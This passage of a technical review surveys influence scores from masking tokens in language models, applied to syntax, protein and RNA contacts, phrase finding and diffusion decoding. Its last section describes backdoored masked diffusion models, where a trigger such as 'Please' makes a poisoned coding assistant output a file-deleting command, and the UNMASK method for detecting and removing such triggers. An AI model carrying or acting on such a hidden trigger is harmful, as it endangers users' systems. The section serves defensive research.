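The gradient norm, the simplest measure, performed best for BERT and clearly beat LIME when two tokens worked together. This result is compatible with saturation, because precision depends only on how words rank within one text. LIME fits a linear formula, which can't represent a token that matters only when another is present, so its lower scores don't show that every method that hides words would do worse. Perturbed masking doesn't fit such a formula, and hiding either token of a pair would show its full effect.

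Bastings and colleagues found that small choices could greatly reduce the precision of a gradient method. When they averaged the entries of the gradient instead of taking its norm, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancelled. The baseline for integrated gradients mattered as much. For a single token in short reviews, precision was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with [MASK] and 0.79 with the padding token. For the order of two tokens in the same reviews, precision with these baselines was 0.31, 0.71 and 0.14, respectively. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

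Gradient times input may fail in BERT for a mathematical reason. BERT normalises each token's embedding before its first layer, so multiplying the embedding by a positive number $c$ hardly changes the output. If $F(c\,\mathbf{e}_j) = F(\mathbf{e}_j)$ for every $c$, then differentiating with respect to $c$ gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j} F \cdot \mathbf{e}_j = 0$$

The score would then be close to zero however much the word mattered. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests. The explanation applies only if the program takes the gradient before the normalisation. The ranking of the methods reversed with an older recurrent network. Gradient times input found the single token every time, and the gradient norm did much worse on pairs.

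LIME usually did better with the unknown-word token than with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because [MASK] doesn't appear in BERT's training for text classification. This may not be a problem for perturbed masking, which uses BERT to predict masked tokens, the task for which it learned to handle [MASK]. For the same reason, the gradient norm's success in classification may not carry over to predictions at a masked position. The planted tokens were also artificial and decisive, whereas an ordinary preposition or adjective usually has a weaker influence and shares it with other words.

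### The missing direct comparison

None of these studies computed impact matrices and gradients for the same sentences, so they can't show whether perturbed masking gives better results than the gradient norm, which takes less compute. To compare them, a program could mask each word of the PUD sentences in turn, score the other words with Dist, Prob and the gradient norm, and build trees from all three with the same algorithm. Rank correlations within each row would show whether the measures rank the context words similarly. Scoring the longer links separately would show whether the extra runs of BERT recover any grammar that a single backward pass misses.

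## Tests on proteins and RNA, where contacts are known

Masked language models are also trained on protein, RNA and DNA sequences. These molecules are chains of small units, and a model can learn to fill in a missing unit as BERT fills in a missing word. Many of the chains fold into a particular shape, and researchers can measure which units end up close together. They can then compare influence scores with physical distances, which, unlike treebank links, don't depend on an annotation scheme.

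A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. RNA is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds (A, C, G and U). DNA is also a chain of nucleotides, but has T in place of U. When RNA folds back on itself, A usually pairs with U, and G with C. Two positions that are close together in the folded molecule are in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain.

Contacts affect which sequences survive evolution. If a mutation turns the A of an A–U pair into a G, a second mutation from U to C restores a stable pair. Positions in contact therefore tend to change together, a pattern called coevolution. The older way to find it is to line up many related sequences and look for positions that vary together. A masked model that has learned these patterns should change its prediction for one position when a position in contact with it changes.

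### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested this on ESM-2, a masked language model for proteins. They ran the model on the original protein, then replaced one amino acid with each of the other kinds in turn. After each replacement they recorded how much the logits of all 20 amino acids changed at every position, and they repeated this along the whole chain. If $z_{j,b}$ is the logit for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, and $\mathbf{x}_{i \to a}$ is the protein with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, the result is

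$$J[i,a,j,b] = z_{j,b}(\mathbf{x}_{i \to a}) - z_{j,b}(\mathbf{x})$$

They called this table the categorical Jacobian because it records the effect of changing a whole category, while an ordinary Jacobian contains gradients. After centring the values on their averages and combining the two directions of each pair, they reduced the 20 × 20 values for a pair of positions to one number, and then subtracted a background:

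$$C_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J[i,a,j,b]^2}, \qquad \hat{C}_{ij} = C_{ij} - \frac{\sum_k C_{ik} \sum_k C_{kj}}{\sum_{k,l} C_{kl}}$$

The background is the score we would expect a pair to have, given how strongly each position interacts with the chain in general. Suppose all the scores add up to 200. If a pair has a score of 9 and its row and column add up to 40 and 30, its background is 6 and its corrected score is 3. If another pair has a score of 10 and its row and column add up to 60 and 40, its background is 12 and its corrected score is −2. The second pair had the higher raw score only because both of its positions score highly with everything. Main verbs may attract too many words in BERT's trees for the same reason.

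Zhang and colleagues counted two amino acids as in contact if their central carbon atoms were less than 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) apart. For a protein of $L$ amino acids, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart and calculated the share that were real contacts. The table shows the average share across 1,431 proteins. The contact head is a supervised predictor that uses ESM-2's attention weights, and the linear model estimates coevolution from aligned sequences.

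| Method | Trained on known contacts | Needs related sequences as input | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact head | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| Categorical Jacobian | No | No | 0.80 |
| Linear model | No | Yes | 0.67 |

Links between neighbours, which account for much of the agreement with treebanks, can't contribute to these figures. However, every protein in the test had more than 1,000 known relatives, and ESM-2 is more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data.

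The study also compared small and large changes to the input. Very small changes, which approximate a gradient, hardly affected ESM-2's output and gave less accurate contact predictions. Accuracy rose with the size of the change and was highest when one amino acid completely replaced another. At least for this model, the extra runs recover information that a gradient misses.

ESM-2 could predict contacts accurately without having learned the physics of folding. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 shortened proteins, each missing part of a folded region. ESMFold, which predicts shapes using ESM-2, gave most of them nearly the same shape as the matching part of the full protein. Such shapes are unlikely because they expose water-repelling surfaces that the missing part normally covers, though Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory measurements of the shortened proteins. They concluded that ESM-2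 looks up statistics about pairs of short sequence patterns.

In further tests that support this reading, the researchers masked everything except two segments in contact, each 11 amino acids long, then gradually revealed the surrounding amino acids. For segments close together in the chain, half of the predicted contacts returned once about 16 amino acids were visible on each side, and revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing random positions. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 visible on each side and fully present with 14. One position's influence on another can thus change abruptly as more of the context is revealed, which a score computed from a single context doesn't show.

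### Substitution compared with masking

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, applied a similar procedure to models of DNA and RNA. They replaced each nucleotide with the three alternatives and recorded the change in the odds of every nucleotide at every other position. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The dependency score is the largest change, in either direction:

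$$e_{ij} = \max_{a \neq x_i,\; b} \left| \log_2 \frac{\text{odds}(x_j = b \mid \mathbf{x}_{i \to a})}{\text{odds}(x_j = b \mid \mathbf{x})} \right|$$

In one yeast transfer RNA (tRNA), a small molecule that helps cells build proteins, the T at position 1 pairs with the A at position 72. Replacing that T with an A caused the largest change, which was in the predicted odds of a T at position 72. A T there would pair with the new A.

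| | Perturbed masking | Categorical Jacobian | Nucleotide dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context position | [MASK] | Every other amino acid | Every other nucleotide |
| Predicted position | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Change recorded | Vector, or probability of the true word | Logits of all 20 amino acids | Odds of all four nucleotides |
| Model runs for 100 positions | 5,050 | 1,901 | 301 |

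Leaving the predicted position visible saves many runs, because one altered input gives the changes at every other position. But as with BERT, the probability of a visible unit may hardly change. Using odds or logits partly solves this problem. If the probability of the true nucleotide falls from 0.99 to 0.98, Prob records only 0.01, but the odds fall from 99 to 49, a change of about 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Recording values for the other nucleotides also shows which alternative the new context favours.

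Tomaz da Silva and colleagues compared their substitution score with a gradient-based version and one that replaced the context nucleotide with [MASK]. On 172 yeast tRNAs, the substitution score identified the paired positions almost perfectly, and both alternatives did worse. The same was true for splice sites, the two ends of a stretch that cells cut out of an RNA copy of a gene.

Masking may do worse here because the predicted nucleotide is still visible. From the A at position 72, the model can infer that the masked nucleotide at position 1 is probably a T, so the mask removes little information. A substitution at position 1 instead contradicts the visible A. The substitution score also takes the largest result from three tests, while masking provides only one. Because the masked version did not hide the predicted nucleotide, its weaker results don't show how full perturbed masking would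 perform. They contrast with Li and colleagues' translation experiment, where random words worked about as well as a fixed replacement.

### RNA structures and binding sites

For a broader test, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used RiNALMo, a language model trained on 36 million RNA sequences. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well its dependency scores separated contacts from other pairs. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen contact scores higher than a randomly chosen non-contact, so chance gives 0.5. It was typically above 0.9 for most of the nine RNA families tested.

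This measure can be high even when the top-scoring pairs are wrong. An RNA of 76 nucleotides has 2,850 possible pairs. If 21 are contacts and 5% of the others outrank all of them, the area is still 0.95, although none of the 141 highest-scoring pairs is a contact. Specialised tools, including a version of RiNALMo trained on known structures, predicted the ordinary pairs better than the dependency scores did.

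The dependency scores were more useful for contacts that such tools usually ignore. For contacts other than the standard pairs, the area was 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the supervised RiNALMo. For pseudoknots, in which lines drawn between the paired positions cross, the dependency scores reached 0.92. In one tRNA, six pairs that looked like errors were real contacts in the three-dimensional shape.

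Disagreements between the scores and a reference are easier to investigate in molecules than in sentences. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues searched the bacterium *E. coli* for regions where the scores suggested a folded RNA but databases listed none. They treated living cells with a chemical that marks unpaired A and C nucleotides, and also checked related genomes for coevolution. Both kinds of evidence supported four previously unknown structures. No comparable test exists for the idea that BERT has its own syntax, because nobody can measure the correct head of a word like *on*.

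The scores also revealed functional links that involve no contact within the molecule. Proteins that control genes bind to short stretches of DNA, and these stretches appeared as square blocks along the diagonal, like the phrases in Wu and colleagues' heatmaps. In yeast, a score for such blocks identified binding sites about as well as patterns derived from binding experiments, even though those patterns had helped to define the correct answers. The two splice sites of a yeast gene depended on each other more than other pairs of nucleotides the same distance apart did. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports dependencies between splice sites in a model that reads aligned genomes.

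Some strong dependencies reflect neither contacts nor function. When Tomaz da Silva and colleagues inserted two copies of a random sequence into otherwise random DNA, each nucleotide depended on its counterpart in the other copy, because the model had learned to recognise repetition. Models that predict six nucleotides at a time produced artificial blocks six positions wide. Maps from models trained only on human DNA did not show the structure of human tRNAs, while maps from models trained on many species showed at least parts of it, even when the training data included no human DNA. A poor influence map can therefore result from the model rather than the score.

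### Later tests on proteins

Part of the categorical Jacobian's accuracy may come from ESM-2 having memorized proteins in its training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, tested the method on 29 proteins that were unlikely to be in that data or to have close relatives there. With a smaller ESM-2 model and a stricter definition of contact than in the original test, precision was 0.733 on 200 of Zhang and colleagues' proteins but 0.369 on the 29 new ones. Some of this drop may be because contacts in the new proteins are harder to predict.

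On the new proteins, averaging the weights of ten attention heads gave 0.459 with a single run of the model. Thorstenson chose the heads using ten other proteins with known contacts, an advantage the Jacobian method did not have. The result still shows that attention weights can be informative when researchers know which heads to use.

Thorstenson also replaced the change in logits with the Euclidean distance that the final vector moves, as in Dist. On the 200 proteins, precision was 0.732, almost identical to that of the logit version. The two versions ranked pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.95 between their scores. This makes it less likely that distances mostly measure changes irrelevant to the prediction, at least for ESM-2. It also suggests another reason why Dist gave better trees than Prob for BERT, which is that Dist, like both versions in this test, reflects changes across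 the alternative tokens.

*Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports, however, that the categorical Jacobian is noisy on RNA models. It obtained a clearer signal by perturbing embeddings instead, and also found memorisation in common tests of RNA structure.

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) questioned whether accurate contact predictions show that a model uses coevolution. They consistently swapped the names of the amino acids, for example writing every L as K. Renaming preserves which positions vary together, so a linear model fitted to the renamed sequences finds exactly the same contacts. When they randomly renamed all 20 amino acids, ESM-2 kept an average of only 1.5% of its original top-scoring contacts across nine proteins. It kept 65.5% when they swapped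 names only between chemically similar amino acids.

This rules out a calculation that ignores amino acid identity, but not the claim by Zhang and colleagues that ESM-2 stores coevolutionary statistics from its training. Those statistics would be about particular amino acids and would no longer fit after renaming, whereas the linear model can learn the new names. To make the comparison fairer, Batra and Keluskar tested MSA Transformer, which reads aligned sequences as input, and it kept only 14.7%. That model was also trained on proteins with normal names, so unfamiliar input remains a possible explanation. Batra and Keluskar argue against it because the probability ESM-2 assigned to the sequences stopped falling once about six names had changed, while the overlap kept falling.

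### What carries over to sentences

The molecular results show that researchers can recover distant links from a model trained only to fill gaps, without training a probe. Low treebank scores therefore don't mean that influence scores can't find structure. But the successful methods differ from perturbed masking, and contacts differ from grammatical links. A mutation at one end of a contact can destabilise the whole molecule, and evolution has produced thousands of related sequences with the same fold. A subject and its verb usually restrict each other much less, and most sentences have no such family of variants.

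The scoring is also more lenient for proteins. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only the $L/2$ strongest pairs, while a dependency tree has to attach every word, including those for which the model provides little evidence. A fairer comparison would measure how many of the strongest impacts between distant words match treebank links, without first building a tree.

Background correction would be easy to add to that test. Substitution is harder because BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, while proteins have only 20 amino acids. Trying 20 plausible replacements for each word of a 20-word sentence would take 401 runs, about twice as many as perturbed masking. The replacements would also have to preserve the grammar. Changing *on* to *every* in "It closed on Sunday" alters the sentence's structure, so a change in the prediction of *Sunday* would reflect the new structure as well as the influence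 of *on*.

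## Whether the scores help when put to use

Researchers can also judge impact scores by whether a program works better with them. Wu and colleagues tested this by classifying opinions with trees built from BERT's impact scores. Later systems used the scores to find phrases and edit sentences, and researchers now compute similar scores in masked diffusion language models. The scores are only one part of each system, so the most informative experiments replace only the scores.

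### Trees for classifying opinions

Aspect-based sentiment classification identifies the opinion a review expresses about one item, called the aspect. For example, "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" is negative about the fajitas and positive about the salads. Words near the aspect usually matter most, and a program can measure nearness by counting the words between the two in the sentence or the links between them in a dependency tree.

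Wu and colleagues took an existing network, the Proximity-Weighted Convolution Network, which weights each word by its distance from the aspect, and varied the source of the distances. One version used trees from spaCy, a parser with a reported UAS of 94.5 on the Penn Treebank. Another used trees built with the Eisner algorithm from BERT's Dist impacts. Distances ignore the direction of links, so they are unaffected when BERT's trees reverse the link between *on* and *Sunday*.

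The table also includes an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network that doesn't use these distances. Macro-F1 weights each opinion class equally, however common it is.

| Source of distances | Laptops, accuracy | Laptops, macro-F1 | Restaurants, accuracy | Restaurants, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy trees | 76.08 | 72.02 | 80.98 | 72.28 |
| BERT trees | 75.99 | 72.01 | 81.21 | 73.00 |
| Word positions | 75.23 | 71.71 | 81.12 | 71.81 |
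| Chain trees | 74.39 | 70.78 | 80.82 | 72.71 |
| None (LSTM) | 69.63 | 63.51 | 77.99 | 66.91 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT's trees were as useful as the parser's on laptop reviews and slightly better on restaurant reviews. But the parser's trees hardly helped. Compared with word positions, they raised accuracy by 0.85 points on laptop reviews and lowered it by 0.14 on restaurant reviews. Matching them is therefore weak evidence that BERT has learned a useful grammar.

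The gaps may also be smaller than the variation between runs. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random starting values, but Wu and colleagues did not report how much the runs varied. Comparing the chain trees with word positions gives a rough indication. The two give the network almost the same information, because the number of links between two words in a chain equals the difference in their positions. Yet their accuracies differ by 0.84 points on laptops and 0.30 on restaurants, where the chain has lower accuracy but a macro-F1 that is 0.90 higher. Grammar can't explain these gaps, though small differences in how the program turns distances into weights might contribute to them.

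By this standard, the 0.23-point gap between BERT's trees and the parser's on the restaurant data means very little. The most convincing gap is the 1.60 points between BERT's trees and the chains on the laptop data, but BERT's trees beat plain word positions by only 0.76 points there and 0.09 on the restaurant data.

Averaging over runs also does not remove the uncertainty from a limited test set. If two networks have similar accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 100 of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point.

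The trees in this experiment also differ from those in the main treebank tests. Wu and colleagues added a preference for short links, which makes the trees more like chains, and chose the word whose row had the largest total as the root instead of taking the root from a treebank. They did not report results without the preference for short links, so it's unclear how much the accuracy depends on it.

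### Trees from a model trained on the task

*Does syntax matter?* (2021) also used perturbed masking to build trees for this task, but it compared trees from pretrained models before and after further training on sentiment classification. It tested these trees, and trees from a parser, in three kinds of tree-based network on six datasets in four languages. After the further training, the trees linked words more closely to those that express sentiment. These trees improved networks that use GloVe, whose word vectors are the same in every sentence.

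This result supports the claim that impact trees can carry useful information from one model to another. It also suggests that the trees may help for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In the sentence about fajitas, a direct link from *salads* to *great* would help a classifier whether or not linguists would draw it. The further training uses labelled opinions, so the improved trees contain information about the task that neither a parser nor the original BERT received. Their usefulness therefore isn't evidence that BERT learned a better grammar from plain text.

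*Does syntax matter?* also found that RoBERTa, after further training and with only a small classifier on top and no tree as input, matched or nearly matched the best published results. The paper attributes this to better implicit syntactic information, but the result also means that a strong model may gain little from receiving its own links as a separate input. Impact trees seem most helpful to a weaker network that has no other access to what the larger model learned.

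### Finding phrases

Some applications need only the impacts between neighbouring words. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model as an Annotator*, used them to find informative phrases of two or more words, such as technical terms and names. Their program measures how much each word affects the prediction of the word before it, and cuts the sentence wherever this impact falls below a threshold. The rule resembles Su's method for separating Chinese words, except that Su averaged the impacts in both directions.

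Suppose the impacts between neighbours in "Cheap sensors detect early heart failure" are 6, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the 40th percentile of the values in the sentence, here 4.2. The impacts of 2 and 3 fall below it, so the program cuts on both sides of *detect* and leaves "cheap sensors" and "early heart failure" as candidates. Because the threshold is relative, the program cuts about 40% of the gaps in every sentence, however many phrases the sentence contains.

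A filter then removes uninformative words and keeps only noun phrases. Zhang and colleagues used the remaining phrases to train BART to produce phrases, and combined its output with the original candidates. They tested the system on 200 sentences from computer science papers and 200 from news articles. The noun-phrase baseline uses the same filter but no impacts. UCPhrase, an earlier system, trains a classifier on word sequences found in each document.

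| Method | Science: precision | Science: recall | Science: F1 | News: precision | News: recall | News: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases, no impacts | 58.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Impacts | 72.4 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| BART trained on those phrases | 78.2 | 63.5 | 70.1 | 79.6 | 61.7 | 69.5 |
| Impacts and BART combined | 71.9 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
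| UCPhrase | 69.9 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 73.5 |

The top two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the impact matrix. Cutting by impacts raises precision by about 14 points in both collections and lowers recall by 7 to 8, for a gain in F1 of 3.2 on science and 4.1 on news. Many noun phrases, such as "rapid development", are not informative, and the cuts evidently remove some of them. This is better evidence of practical value than the sentiment results, although Zhang and colleagues used hand-labelled sentences to help choose the threshold, and the baseline has no such setting. They also didn't try cutting by another measure of association, such as ordinary PMI, so the gain may not require perturbed masking.

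In the two collections, the complete system beats UCPhrase by 1.4 and 2.6 points, while impacts alone do worse than UCPhrase in both. Most of the improvement over impacts alone comes from combining two lists of phrases, which raises recall. Zhang and colleagues also tested BART without the impact-based phrases in the final output, but BART had learned from those phrases, so the matrix still influenced the results.

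They also tried cosine similarity and KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance and saw no significant difference. The choice of distance may matter less for finding boundaries between neighbours than for building whole trees.

### Choosing which word to edit

In *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2022) used impacts to guide a program that writes sentences. One task was to write a sentence containing given keywords, such as *change* and *hours*. The program starts with the keywords in a row and makes at most 100 edits, each of which inserts, replaces or deletes one token. Earlier programs chose the position of each edit at random, which can waste many steps.

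Fu and colleagues assumed that a token with little impact on its neighbours fits badly. In the notation used so far, the edit score of token $x_i$ and the probability of choosing it are

$$E_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_{i+1}, x_i) + f(x_{i-1}, x_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(E_i)}{\sum_l \exp(E_l)}$$

A token with an average impact of 5 on its neighbours is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with an average impact of 8, since $e^3$ is about 20. After choosing a position, the program tries the possible edits and scores each one partly by fluency and partly by the impacts around that position, so the impacts affect the choice of edit as well as the choice of position.

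The assumption is doubtful because misleading words can also have high Dist scores. In "It closed banana Sunday", hiding *banana* could greatly change BERT's prediction of *Sunday*. *Banana* would then be kept because of its high score, even though it is the word that most needs replacing. A word that fits well can have little impact if its neighbours are predictable without it.

Even so, the whole system did well on sentences with keywords. Fu and colleagues compared it with CGMH, which chooses edits at random, and G2LC, which uses gradients to choose them. They measured fluency by the sentences' negative log-likelihood under a separate language model, where lower is better. Human judges also rated the sentences from 0 to 1.

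| Method | How it chooses positions | Steps | Negative log-likelihood | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGMH | At random | 200 | 7.70 | 0.57 |
| G2LC | Gradients | 100 | 7.56 | 0.63 |
| Fu and colleagues, with an LSTM | Impacts | 100 | 7.47 | 0.66 |

The results were mixed for paraphrasing, which means rewriting a question without changing its meaning. Human judges rated the new system's questions more fluent than those of the better G2LC version (0.81 against 0.78), but worse at keeping the meaning (0.76 against 0.81).

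The table can't show whether gradients or masking is better at finding the word to edit, because the systems also differ in how they score edits and what data they use. Fu and colleagues didn't report a version that chose positions at random but kept their other components, so no ablation isolates the effect of the impact matrix.

Computation is less of an obstacle in these two applications than in tree building. If a program needs only the impacts between neighbours, $T$ tokens require $T$ inputs with one mask and $T - 1$ with two. For 20 tokens, this is 39 inputs instead of the 210 required for all pairs.

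### Which words to fill in together

Influence between masked words matters in practice for masked diffusion language models. These models predict every masked position at once, so they can save time by filling in several per step. But no prediction takes into account which words are chosen for the other positions in that step. Suppose a model is completing "She moved to [MASK] [MASK]" and gives *New York* and *Los Angeles* a 50% chance each. If it samples both words at once, it will produce *New Angeles* or *Los York* half the time. Filling in *New* first avoids this, because the model then predicts *York* for the next position.

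*DAWN* (2026) is a method for avoiding such clashes without training the model further. At each step it averages the attention weights in the model's last few layers. It ignores positions that attract attention from almost everywhere, which are often punctuation marks or special tokens, and links two of the remaining positions when the weight between them exceeds a threshold. It fills in linked positions together only if the model is already confident about both. It also accepts less confident predictions at positions linked from visible tokens that the model is confident about.

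The links come from attention, but *DAWN* checks them with a measure much closer to perturbed masking. The check used LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 100 programming problems from HumanEval. At nine points during each answer, the program chose pairs of masked positions, filled in one of them with the model's best guess and ran the model again. It then compared the predictions at the other position by KL divergence:

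$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $P$ is the prediction while both positions are masked, and $Q$ is the prediction after the program fills in one of them. The median change was much larger for linked pairs than for unlinked ones. Tests on other datasets and on Dream showed the same pattern.

Perturbed masking makes the same comparison between hiding one word of a pair and hiding both. But it uses the true word where this check uses the model's guess, and it normally leaves the rest of the sentence visible. Dist also measures how far a vector moves, not how much the predicted probabilities change. *DAWN* doesn't cite Wu and colleagues.

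The check supports using attention to find pairs that influence each other. It matched the two groups by number but not by distance, so if linked positions tend to be closer together, distance may explain part of their larger effect.

On GSM8K, the dependency graph in *DAWN* adds little to a rule about nearby words, much as BERT's trees add little to word positions in sentiment classification. LLaDA-8B-Instruct produced 10.3 tokens per second when filling in one position at a time and 44.7 with *DAWN*'s method, with the same accuracy of 77.94%. LocalLeap, an earlier method that fills in positions near confident tokens more readily, reached 44.2 tokens per second and 77.33% accuracy. When *DAWN* repeated the speed tests three times, its method averaged 45.1 tokens per second and LocalLeap averaged 44.6, with standard deviations of about 0.4. The largest gain over LocalLeap was on a set of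 programming problems with the base version of Dream, where *DAWN*'s method produced 64.6 tokens per second and LocalLeap produced 59.4. The ablations remove the rules that use the graph, but none replaces the graph with links based only on distance.

### Revealing one missing token

In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model should wait to fill in a position until it knows the tokens that position depends on. They first tested the idea on 4 × 4 Sudoku, where the rules determine which cells constrain each other. LLaDA got a target cell wrong in 1.0% of cases when they revealed the seven cells that share its row, column or box, and in 60.2% when they revealed seven other cells. For Dream, the error rates were 0.0% and 19.6%.

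To measure such dependencies without knowing the rules, they revealed the true token at one masked position and recorded the change in the prediction at another. If $R$ is everything visible so far, the effect of revealing token $x_j$ on position $i$ is

$$\Delta(i \leftarrow j) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_j, R) \log \frac{p(w \mid x_j, R)}{p(w \mid R)}$$

The logarithm in this formula is the CPMI of $w$ and $x_j$ when only $R$ is visible. The score averages this CPMI over the words that the model predicts at position $i$ when $x_j$ is also visible. It therefore averages over the words at one position, whereas CPMI uses the actual words at both positions and conditional mutual information averages over both. Like the 2020 formula, the score compares predictions with the second token visible and hidden, but here many other tokens may be hidden as well.

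It also reverses the order of the two predictions in *DAWN*'s check, which can change the result. If revealing *New* changes the probabilities of *York* and *Angeles* from 0.5 each to 0.99 and 0.01, *DAWN*'s formula gives 1.61 and the reversed one gives 0.64.

Berrayana and colleagues then called the largest effect that any single masked token has on position $i$ the Pre-Commit score, $\mu_i$. They proved that if the two highest probabilities at that position differ by more than $\sqrt{2\mu_i}$, revealing any one missing token can't change the top prediction. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the KL divergence is $\mu_i$, no probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\mu_i/2}$. In the worst case, the top word's probability falls by that much and another word's rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by $\sqrt{2\mu_i}$. For example, if the top two probabilities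 are 0.7 and 0.1 and $\mu_i$ is 0.08, the gap of 0.6 can shrink by at most 0.4.

They applied this test to Dream's solutions to 100 full-size Sudoku puzzles. Maximum-margin decoding fills in the position with the largest gap between its top two predictions. The Dependency-Oriented Sampler (DOS) fills in the position that gives the most attention to visible tokens.

| Tokens filled in | Maximum margin | DOS |
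|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed stable by the proof | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| No guarantee, but no single reveal changes them | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| A single reveal changes them | 23.9% | 40.5% |

The scores helped distinguish correct tokens from wrong ones. With maximum margin, 76.8% of the guaranteed tokens were correct, compared with 7.5% of those that a single reveal could change. Stability didn't ensure accuracy, since almost a quarter of the guaranteed tokens were wrong.

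DOS did poorly on Sudoku because it filled in the puzzle from left to right, although Sudoku has no such order. It got 49.4% of the cells right, the same as plain left-to-right decoding, while maximum margin got 72.2%. Attention in the first layer tends to fall with distance, so DOS usually fills the position next to the visible text first. Taking the attention from later layers hardly changed the order on Sudoku. These results strengthen the suspicion that distance explains part of *DAWN*'s result, but they don't test *DAWN* directly, because it also relies on the model's confidence and uses attention differently.

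The Pre-Commit score can't replace attention in a working decoder, because it requires the correct tokens. Using the model's guesses instead, as in *DAWN*'s check, would remove that requirement, but a wrong guess could then hide a real dependency. The score would also need a separate run for each masked position at every step, while attention weights come from the run the model makes anyway.

### Finding the trigger of a backdoor

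A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model acts normally until its input contains a certain trigger. For example, the word *Please* could cause one poisoned coding assistant to output a command that deletes files. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers by masking each token of the prompt in turn and measuring how much the predicted answer changes.

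The UNMASK method starts with every position of the answer masked. To score a prompt token, it compares the model's predictions with and without that token and averages the KL divergence over the answer positions that change most. Because the answer is already masked, UNMASK needs to mask only one more token, whereas the 2020 method must first mask the word to be predicted. UNMASK also measures a token's influence on the whole answer, while an impact matrix has a separate score for each pair of tokens.

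Influence alone would produce false alarms, because an ordinary word such as *sort* should strongly affect the code that a model writes. UNMASK therefore also checks whether the rest of the prompt makes the token more likely. Let $c$ be the token's probability when only that token and the answer are masked, and $m$ its probability when the whole prompt is masked too. The independence score is

$$\text{Ind} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

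The logarithm of $c/m$ is the CPMI between the token and the rest of the prompt, treated as one span. UNMASK multiplies independence by influence to get a suspicion score. The following values are invented.

| Token | Influence | $c$ | $m$ | Independence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Ordinary word | 5 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ordinary word has more influence, but its presence makes sense given the prompt, so the trigger gets the higher suspicion score. A prompt of 50 tokens requires only 52 inputs, which the model can process together before it starts answering.

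Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK in 40 settings with two kinds of attack and four models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, it detected 99.3% of inputs with a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best existing defence they adapted. It also located the trigger correctly more than 99% of the time. They then trained the poisoned models on 512 clean prompts to remove the backdoor, which reduced the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%.

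These are the clearest practical gains from masking tokens to measure influence, but the task suits the method unusually well. A trigger has to control the output strongly to be useful to an attacker, and researchers know where they put it. The detection rate also comes from the combined score, not from influence alone. Piskorz and colleagues found that long runs of masks can disturb LLaDA's predictions. This is more likely to affect the independence score than the influence score. UNMASK measures influence by comparing two inputs with the same number of masks in the answer, but the independence score uses $m$, which comes from an input whose prompt and answer are entirely masked.

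An attacker who knows about the defence could try to train the model so that masking the trigger hardly changes its first predictions. Wang and colleagues tried this in one configuration, and the attack itself became much less successful.
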